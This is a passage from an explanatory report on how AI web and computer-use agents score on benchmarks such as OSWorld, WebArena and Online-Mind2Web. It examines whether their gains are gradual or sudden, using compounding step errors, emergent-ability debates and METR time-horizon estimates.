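OSWorld 2.0 has a similar guarantee. Two people work through every task, and the developers remove any that remain impossible or unclear. These people are far from typical users, and the team's annotators learned the software from tutorials and manuals before writing tasks for it. Most office workers would fail one task, which is to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts.

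A fair comparison would give ordinary workers the same tasks and score them by the same strict rule. Over an hour and a half of work, many people would forget an attachment or enter a wrong date, and one such mistake would make a nearly perfect result count as a failure.

### Two readings of the cycle

Some people see each new low score as proof that agents still can't do real work. Others think constantly replacing tests hides how much agents have achieved. Good evidence supports both views, but for different kinds of work.

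The main evidence for a real gap is the kind of mistakes agents make. Ignoring a message about a changed budget, or submitting a claim without checking it, would be poor work from an employee however the test was designed. WebArena-Pro has similar examples. In one run, Kimi 3.1 Pro gathered the details for a sales order and filled it in, but reached the step limit before saving it. The step limit doesn't explain most failures, however, since only 92 of the 633 failed runs by the five strongest agents used all their steps. The agents also did worse on tasks that involved more than one application. Opus 5.5 completed 55.2% of these, compared with 65.7% of single-application tasks.

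Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one can hide progress. Epoch AI says that a model that saturates OSWorld can carry out simple, realistic tasks in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. The best agent in 2024 failed at nearly nine in ten of these tasks. Agents can now do most of them, but that improvement is easy to miss when the headline score comes from a new test and drops to 20%. Artificial Analysis tried and failed to find fair tasks that would separate the top models on office work in a browser, which also suggests that these models have little difficulty left in operating the page itself.

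New tests don't stay hard for long either. In the months after OSWorld 2.0 was released, Simular, another company that helped create it, reported that its agent completed 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt. That is about $56 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8 in June, although the two may have been tested on different releases of the benchmark.

The drop in the best score from one test to the next is therefore weak evidence of whether agents have improved or got worse. Comparing one model's results on both tests is more informative. Opus 4.8's scores of 83.5% and 20.6% show that an agent can do well on two-minute tasks and still fail most jobs that take an hour or two.

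How much this matters depends on how much of people's work resembles the new tasks, and nobody has measured that well. OSWorld 2.0 matched its tasks to occupations and their total wages. The largest shares went to preparing documents (23.8%), software and databases (17.8%), and finance and operations (16.3%). This shows which jobs the tasks resemble, but not how often people in those jobs do anything similar. A random sample of real work would be better evidence, but is hard to get. When the project sent out questionnaires asking people to describe their tasks and supply the files, few answers led to usable tasks, and its own trained annotators produced about 90% of the benchmark.

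## Why can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

A web task usually counts as a success only if the agent gets everything right, so small improvements can add up to a sudden rise in the score. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will nearly always fail a 318-step task, while one that does so 99.9% of the time will usually complete it. Other jumps are real, because an agent that gains a missing ability, such as sight, can start completing tasks it could never do before.

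Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that gains could look continuous or abrupt depending on the measure. Researchers were already debating this about language models in general.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on a test of short sums, while versions trained with more scored well above chance. Such jumps were hard to predict. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design, simply because it was much larger.

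*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring caused the jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and three successively larger models get each token right with probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If the whole answer has to match, the models score 0.2%, 8% and 59% (0.3⁵, 0.6⁵ and 0.9⁵), which looks like a leap. But the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5.

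When they scored GPT-3's sums by how far each answer was from the right one, the jump became a smooth rise. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. A small test can easily miss such successes. For example, an agent that completes 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

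Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could disguise gradual gains. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks. That objection is weak, because choosing a category is all-or-nothing too. Wei gives a stronger reply in the later *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, noting that on some tasks even measures with partial credit jump at the same model size. He also argues that exact match is often what people care about, since 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an analogy. As an athlete's jumps get steadily higher, the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and many real tasks, especially ones that involve reasoning, are a series of such hurdles.

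The same applies to web agents. A booking that lacks only the final click is useless to the traveller, so a jump in completed bookings matters even if the agent's underlying skill rose smoothly. But predicting the next jump requires measuring that underlying skill.

Even that may not be enough, because multiple-choice scores also depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5.

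Later experiments found jumps that the scoring can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on exam questions with three measures, two of them continuous. On all three, performance improved markedly only once the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure of error.

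Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, and tested whether each could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply from one saved version of the model to the next. The timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

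The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real internal change, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and each task was a single prediction. Using a website takes many skills. If a model learns each one suddenly but at different times, its overall score can still rise smoothly.

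Other jumps do seem to come from accumulated errors. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero on a set of reasoning problems, and scores rose sharply above that level. One group of problems ended with a simple division, which hardly requires a new ability. The paper suggests that mistakes in earlier steps had been adding up.

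*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. There is evidence both for jumps that come from the choice of measure and for jumps that don't, so each one needs its own explanation.

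### How step errors multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 53% | 4% | Practically 0 |
| 0.97 | 83% | 40% | 0.006% |
| 0.99 | 94% | 74% | 4% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 73% |

The last two columns use the average number of actions per task on OSWorld (about 30) and OSWorld 2.0 (318 for Claude Opus 4.7). Raising the per-step success rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate on the 6-step task and 69 points on the 318-step task. The same improvement would therefore barely change scores on a benchmark of short tasks but look like a breakthrough on a benchmark of long ones.

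The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete with a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Once agents are accurate, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets them manage tasks about ten times as long.

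This simple model predicts one real result surprisingly well. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that leading agents complete 79 to 83% of tasks on the original OSWorld. At 30 steps per task, that implies a success rate of 0.992 to 0.994 per step. The model then predicts that an agent would complete 8 to 14% of tasks at 318 steps, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% when it took one action at a time. Some of the match is luck, since the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks also differ in other ways and the action count includes retries.

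The assumption that steps are independent is clearly wrong, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit for the tokens in their model. Opus 4.8's best run earned 54.8% of the credit on OSWorld 2.0, which has about 27 checkpoints per task. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 0.548, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million (0.548²⁷), but it completed 20.6%. Agents tend to pass nearly all the checkpoints in some tasks and few in others, so the success rate rises less steeply than pⁿ.

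Completion can still rise much faster than partial credit. Among agents that took one action at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 41.5% of the credit and completed 8.3% of the tasks, while Opus 4.8 earned 49.3% and completed 18.5%. Opus earned about a fifth more credit but completed more than twice as many tasks.

### Repairing mistakes

A failed step doesn't have to ruin a task, because an agent that clicks the wrong link can go back. If it repairs a failed step with probability r, the success rate per step becomes

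p′ = p + (1 − p)r.

The remaining error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 0.99 and r at 0.9, p′ is 0.999, so repairing nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. On a 318-step task, this raises the success rate from 4% to 73%. With the same repair rate, an agent with p at 0.97 would succeed 38% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent with p at 0.99 that repairs nothing.

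A sudden improvement in long tasks can therefore come from better checking, even if the agent clicks and reads no better than before. The chance of repairing a mistake, r, is the chance that the agent notices it times the chance that it then fixes it. In the accounting task from SaaS-Bench, the agent never noticed that it had created the wrong type of customer, so r for that mistake was zero, however easy the fix would have been.

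Agents have probably become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reviewed failed runs on software tasks and found that newer models adapted to mistakes more often instead of repeating an action that had failed. We can't infer r from the small share of effort that agents devoted to recovery on OSWorld 2.0, since a good agent might need only one click to fix a mistake.

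### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent is as likely to fail at step 300 as at step 3. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same assumption to METR's data, measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person. With a constant failure rate, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

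This fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve. But it predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, while METR found a ratio of only a quarter to a sixth.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

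S(t) = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, c sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of k for three workers who each complete half of all one-hour tasks.

| Shape of the curve | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks |
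|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant rate) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| k = 0.6 (AI agents) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

A lower k raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. A jump on long tasks is then less dramatic because the success rate starts higher.

But a falling curve doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks overall. A constant failure rate would predict 20% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 36%, because it still completes most of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

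Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's can't rule it out, however precisely researchers measure them. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is even compatible with a failure rate that rises during every task. Running each task several times helps, because the runs share the task's difficulty. But researchers then have to assume that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be in a short one.

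Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, had to calculate either 24 or 48 values, and the first 24 were identical in both versions. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a follow-up, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model also did worse on the same steps in a longer task.

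Sinha and colleagues found a different reason for accuracy to fall. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time. The task required no planning, and the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by the wrong totals in this way.

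Neither experiment used websites, but a long web task also fills the prompt with earlier pages and actions, including mistakes. A web agent's success rate per step may therefore fall as the task goes on. A new model that handles long prompts better could show a sudden jump in scores on long tasks while its scores on short ones hardly change.

### When a barrier comes down

An interface barrier works differently, because one factor is zero and no improvement elsewhere can make up for it. Suppose a task requires the agent to plan correctly, see something on the page and find the right place to click, and that these succeed independently:

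chance of success = planning × seeing × grounding.

If planning succeeds with probability 0.6 and grounding with probability 0.9, an agent that cannot see completes 0.6 × 0 × 0.9 = 0% of these tasks. A new model that sees correctly with probability 0.95 would complete 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 51%.

On a whole benchmark, the jump is much smaller. If a quarter of the tasks need sight and the agent completes 54% of the rest (0.6 × 0.9), the total is

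- before: 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.405, or about 41%
- after: 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.513 = 0.533, or about 53%

The total therefore rises by only 13 points, although a whole class of tasks has gone from impossible to better than even.

How much the agent gains from sight depends on its other abilities. If planning succeeded only 10% of the time, sight would raise the success rate on tasks that need it from 0 to 9%, and the overall rate by about 2 points. If planning still succeeded 60% of the time but grounding only 20%, the rate on these tasks would rise to 11%. Agents were in a similar position in early 2024. Better grounding would later bring most of the gain, and people might credit it with the whole improvement, even though these tasks need both sight and grounding.

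An agent can also gain an ability gradually. Being able to read charts makes a chart-based task possible, but errors still multiply. If the agent has to read ten numbers from a chart and reads each correctly 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Roughly a quarter of WebArena-Pro's tasks need audio or video, so the benchmark has a real barrier about as large as the one in the example. The media tools that Kerboua and colleagues tested helped Opus 5.5 complete 15 more tasks, or 5 percentage points on the full set of 300.

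### Telling the two kinds of jump apart

A total score can't show which kind of jump has happened. In the example with sight, the score rose from 41% to 53%. A benchmark of 30-step tasks with no barrier would show the same rise if the success rate per step went from 97.0% to 97.9%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the measure, the prompt or the part of the data examined changes, and whether a mechanism explains it. For web agents, the following evidence would help.

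| Evidence | If small gains multiplied | If a barrier came down |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal scores | They rise gradually before the total does | Subgoals that need the new ability go from near zero to high |
| Accuracy per step | It rises a little on many kinds of step | It jumps on one kind of step |
| Results by type of task | The gain depends mainly on length | The gain is limited to tasks that need the ability, including short ones |
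| A test without the new ability | The score hardly changes | The gain disappears |

Subgoal scores, like those Wang and colleagues reported for desktop tasks, are the easiest of these to collect, but they can have the same problem as the total score. In WebArena-Pro, a criterion counts as failed if it depends on an earlier one that failed. The pass rate for a late criterion can therefore stay near zero until the agent becomes reliable at everything before it, and this low rate looks like a barrier. Researchers can avoid this by starting the agent from a correct halfway point, or by counting only runs that reached the step being measured.

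*OSWorld 2.0* takes the second approach for difficulties such as a page that changes during the task. It labels a run "handled" if the agent dealt with the difficulty, "blocked" if the difficulty made it fail, and "untested" if the agent never reached the difficulty or found a way around it. Without the last label, an agent that fails early for another reason would seem unable to handle a difficulty it never reached.

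Accuracy per step is harder to measure on websites because several actions may be reasonable. Sinha and colleagues could count a step as correct after an earlier mistake if the model added the right number to its wrong total. When a web agent opens the wrong page, the grader has to decide what a sensible next action would be from there.

To tell whether an ability made certain tasks possible, researchers need results by type of task for agents with and without that ability. Koh and colleagues report that GPT-4V completed 19.0% of the VisualWebArena tasks whose instructions include an image and 14.9% of the others. The tasks with images therefore weren't especially hard for that agent, but showing whether vision made them possible would require the same split for the text-only agent.

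The clearest evidence comes from giving one model the same tasks with and without the ability, as Kerboua and colleagues did with audio and video. Comparing an old model with a new one is less informative, because the new one usually plans better as well. The new model may also have learned some skill abruptly during training, as the small models did in the study by Baherwani and colleagues. Researchers would need versions of the model saved during training to detect that, and the companies behind the leading web agents rarely release them.

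## Have web agents' gains been sudden or gradual?

The best scores on web and computer-use benchmarks have risen fairly steadily over periods of a year or more, but within a few months they have often risen in bursts, usually when a company launched a new model. It is hard to attribute any of these bursts to vision, because training, reasoning or the harness nearly always changed too.

### WebArena since 2023

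Steel.dev lists published WebArena scores with their dates. The first row below is Zhou and colleagues' original result. The other rows come from the list and show each time the best score rose by at least a point. A dash means the list doesn't specify.

| Date | Agent | Model | What the agent received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhou and colleagues' agent | GPT-4 | Accessibility tree | 14.4% |
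| August 2024 | Jace AWA-1.5 | Undisclosed | Text from the page's code | 57.1% |
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Screenshots | 58.1% |
| February 2025 | IBM CUGA | Undisclosed | – | 61.7% |
| September 2025 | DeepSky Agent | Undisclosed | – | 66.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with GBOX | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Screenshots | 68.0% |
| December 2025 | ColorBrowserAgent | GPT-5 | – | 71.2% |
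| February 2026 | WebTactix | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Text | 74.3% |

The rise from 14.4% to 57.1% took 13 months. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether it was sudden or gradual. The best score then rose another 17 points over 18 months, and no new record beat the previous one by much more than five points.

The records don't follow the arrival of vision. Operator worked from screenshots and beat Jace's text-based agent by one point. The top score belongs to an agent whose model takes only text. (It leaves out 13 tasks that the agent's developers marked as not applicable. Counting those as failures gives 73.2%.)

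Harnesses explain a large part of the rise. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 54.6% in December 2025 in the WebOperator harness, where it also writes checklists and rates possible actions before the agent takes one. In AgentRewardBench's WebArena runs, the same model had passed 25.6% of the benchmark's own checks. The tasks and model versions may differ, but one would expect such differences to change the score far less than this. In October 2026, NVIDIA reported about 50% for its new Nemotron 3.5 Bolt model, which is lower than the older GPT-4o's score with a more elaborate harness.

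Steel.dev's top 20 contains none of the leading models of late 2026, so WebArena can't show whether they brought a jump.

### OSWorld since 2024

OSWorld tests the use of a whole desktop computer, but its scores are better dated and cover stronger models. The last five scores in this table date from after the July 2025 repairs.

| Date | Agent | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, with accessibility trees | 12.2% |
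| December 2024 | – | 24.5% |
| January 2025 | Operator, with screenshots | 38.1% |
| Mid-July 2025 | – | 45.2% |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with screenshots | 61.4% |
| 3 October 2025 | Agent S3 on GPT-5, ten runs per task | About 70% |
| End of 2025 | – | 72.6% |
| June 2026 | Best model in R&D World's table | 85.4% |
| August 2026 | An agent from a company in Zhejiang, China | 90.2% |

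The two December figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and those for January and July 2025 come from *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025). *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the autumn scores. The most recent figure comes from a Hangzhou news report, Zhao Shinan's *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (2026).

The pace varied a lot. The best score rose by about 1.5 points a month from April to December 2024, then by 13.6 points in less than two months with Operator. It rose by only 7 points in the next half-year, then by 16 in ten weeks.

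Some of this unevenness would appear even if agents improved at a constant rate, because a record changes only when someone publishes a result. If a company's models gain two points a month and the company reports every six months, the public sees 12-point jumps.

Scores also tend to move fastest in the middle of the scale. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, modelled benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve:

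y = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

Here y is the score, x is a measure of general ability, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. One such measure was a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Among leading models, this rating rose almost in a straight line with release date.

The slope of the curve is a × y(1 − y). At a score of 50%, y(1 − y) is 0.25, while at 10% or 90% it is 0.09. The same monthly gain in ability therefore adds points nearly three times as fast at 50% as at 10% or 90%. OSWorld's best score passed 50% in the summer or autumn of 2025, so a fast rise around then would be unsurprising.

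A fairer comparison uses one company's models on one version of the test. These are Claude's scores on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version.

| Model | Date | Score | Gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 35.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 43.9% | 2.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% | 4.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 83.5% | About 2.6 points |

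This looks like a steady climb with one faster stretch. The S-curve is almost as steep at 40% as at 50%, so it explains little of that stretch, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been a larger step than usual. But with about 360 tasks, the margin of error on each gain is roughly 5 to 7 points, so the difference in pace is uncertain. Opus models are also larger than Sonnet models, so the last row reflects a change in model size as well as date.

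### Online-Mind2Web since 2025

Online-Mind2Web has the most varied grading of the three. The best score rose from 61.3% in April 2025 to 97.0%, according to Steel.dev. People graded Operator's 61.3%, but the 97.0% came from a judge built by Browser Use, the company behind that score.

Yutori's Navigator agent has the best human-graded score, 78.7%. Yutori also had people grade Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which scored 69.0%. WebJudge, the judge model that Xue and colleagues built for the benchmark, gives the two agents lower scores of 64.7% and 57.3%.

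The choice of judge can determine whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one. Yutori reported that the score fell from 61.0% for Claude 4.0 to 55.0% for Claude 4.5 when people graded the runs, but rose from 47.7% to 59.3% when WebJudge graded them. With 300 tasks, the fall is within the margin of error and the rise is not, but the two results can't both be good measures of the same change.

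### The launches that might count as jumps

OpenAI's GPT-4V made screenshot agents practical in late 2023, but these agents were still bad at clicking, and GPT-4V didn't set a lasting record on either of the older benchmarks. When OSWorld appeared the following April, the best agent tested on it still worked from text, and GPT-4V completed only about 5% of tasks with screenshots alone. On live websites, SeeAct had done far better than a text-only agent, though the two ran on different versions of GPT-4.

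Anthropic's computer-use release in October 2024 improved the clicking. Anthropic reported that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks using only screenshots, against just under 8% for the next-best screenshot-only model. This nearly doubled the record for screenshot agents, but it was less than 3 points above the text agent's score from six months earlier. General ability had also improved. According to a reader's comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the scores of successive Claude Sonnet versions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 33.4% in June 2024 to 49.0% in October.

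Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a less famous release from February 2025, brought a bigger gain. In the Online-Mind2Web tests by Xue and colleagues, it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 29.0% for version 3.5, with people grading both. The 27-point gain came in four months and was several times the margin of error. Neither the addition of vision nor extended reasoning can explain it, since both versions worked from screenshots and the newer one ran without its extended reasoning mode.

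Steel.dev gives these two results by difficulty:

| Tasks | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 56.6% | 90.4% |
| Medium | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Hard | 14.9% | 32.4% |

Scores rose at every level, so the gain didn't come from a narrow class of tasks that had been impossible before. More accurate clicking and better planning would each help on all tasks, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

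Operator, released a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained 13.6 points on OSWorld, equal to about nine months of progress at the 2024 rate, but only one point on WebArena. The OSWorld gain may have been larger because that test depended more on using the screen, while text agents were already strong on WebArena. OpenAI had combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so the OSWorld gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Operator could also take up to 200 steps per task, according to a comment on *Checking in on AI-2027*.

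The jump in early October 2025 came from a harness, the software that runs a model. Agent S3, from the company Simular, ran GPT-5 ten times on each task and selected one of the runs. It scored about 8 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had four days earlier, although no model had improved in between. A user would have to pay for ten attempts at each task to get the same result.

The largest candidate for a sudden gain in 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported 93.0% on Online-Mind2Web, up from 71.0% for the agent in its Atlas browser, which had come out less than six months earlier. If the judge and settings were the same for both, this is a large and fast improvement. OpenAI hasn't published the runs, so others can't check how much of the gain came from the model.

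More recent models show hardly any gain on OSWorld because little room is left to improve. Opus 5 scored 83.4% in the tests that Wang and colleagues cite, within a fraction of a point of Opus 4.8. But on the harder OSWorld 2.0, it scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8.

### Time horizons

Researchers can get around the limits of a single benchmark by expressing scores as task lengths. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's original study, first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

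In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the idea to nine existing benchmarks, among them WebArena and OSWorld. It uses this curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon. If t equals h, the chance is 50%. The constant β sets how much harder long tasks are than short ones.

Most published results give only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β. For those benchmarks, METR set β at 0.6, the average from its software tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). METR then looked for the h that made the predicted average score match the reported one.

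In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. In web and computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. METR found no sign of stagnation in any area it examined.

METR suggested poor tools as one reason for the short horizons. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But as METR pointed out, this might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents received the page's code.

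The same method gives a rough idea of what happened next. Suppose every OSWorld task takes a person two minutes, which is about the median. Solving the formula for h gives

h = 2 minutes × 2^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / 0.6),

where s is the score.

| Date | Best OSWorld score | Implied horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.2% | 12 seconds | – |
| January 2025 | 38.1% | 1.1 minutes | 3.6 months |
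| End of 2025 | 72.6% | 6 minutes | 4.5 months |
| June 2026 | 85.4% | 15 minutes | 4.5 months |

On this scale, the bursts mostly even out over longer periods. The method also explains the low scores on OSWorld 2.0. Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 13 minutes. Its 20.6% on the newer test, where the median task takes 1.6 hours, implies about 20 minutes. The two scores are consistent with nearly the same level of ability, despite the large gap between them.

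However, the last row of the table could change a lot, because about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. If agents always fail those tasks, the scores should be divided by 0.9 before the calculation. The horizon for June 2026 then becomes 58 minutes instead of 15, and the doubling time in the first half of 2026 shrinks to about 2.4 months, so the trend accelerates instead of staying steady.

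### Is the steady trend real?

The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the smooth trend in METR's software data follows almost automatically from the S-shaped curve. As evidence, it recalculates the horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring results on individual tasks. The objection is stronger for web benchmarks, because METR had to work from overall scores there. A horizon calculated this way stretches the two ends of the score's scale but adds no information about the agent.

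It is also uncertain whether long web tasks are harder for agents in the way the formula assumes. METR listed testing this on WebArena and OSWorld as future work. On some video benchmarks, video length hardly affected scores. Epoch AI reports that only about 12% of OSWorld's tasks require more than 20 steps and doesn't expect task length to explain much of the difference between models.

Even for software tasks, the time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. It found that difficulty barely increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If web tasks behave the same way, agents have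 been in this easier range since 2025, and their horizons would grow quickly with modest gains in ability.

Other checks support the software trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These checks make the long-run growth rate more believable, but not the horizon measured in any particular month.

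The average success rate can also rise smoothly while results on single tasks change suddenly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks change from failure to success at different times, the average rises gradually.

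### Why measuring is getting harder

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), covers AI research and software, not web browsing. According to its full title, AI R&D capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Web benchmarks have similar problems.

The old tests no longer have enough hard tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and METR could only guess how long many of the long ones would take a person.

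These intervals are too wide to distinguish a jump from noise. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly better. The data can show a trend over several years, but not whether progress sped up or slowed down within a single year.

Adding harder tasks helps, but it also changes how existing models score. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The doubling time since 2024 went from 109 days to 89. Repairs to OSWorld had similar effects, lowering Operator's score from 38% to 31% and raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 28% to 36%. Operator went from 10 points ahead to 5 behind, so a gain of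 about 10 points between a score on the old version and one on the new is weak evidence of progress.

The November update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report on the results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to grade such work, which is slow, and graders may disagree.

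Horizons kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. There is no comparable measurement of web agents for late 2026. Artificial Analysis considers the other public browser benchmarks nearly saturated for the leading models, so those tests would probably not show a jump now.

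### Forecasts and outcomes

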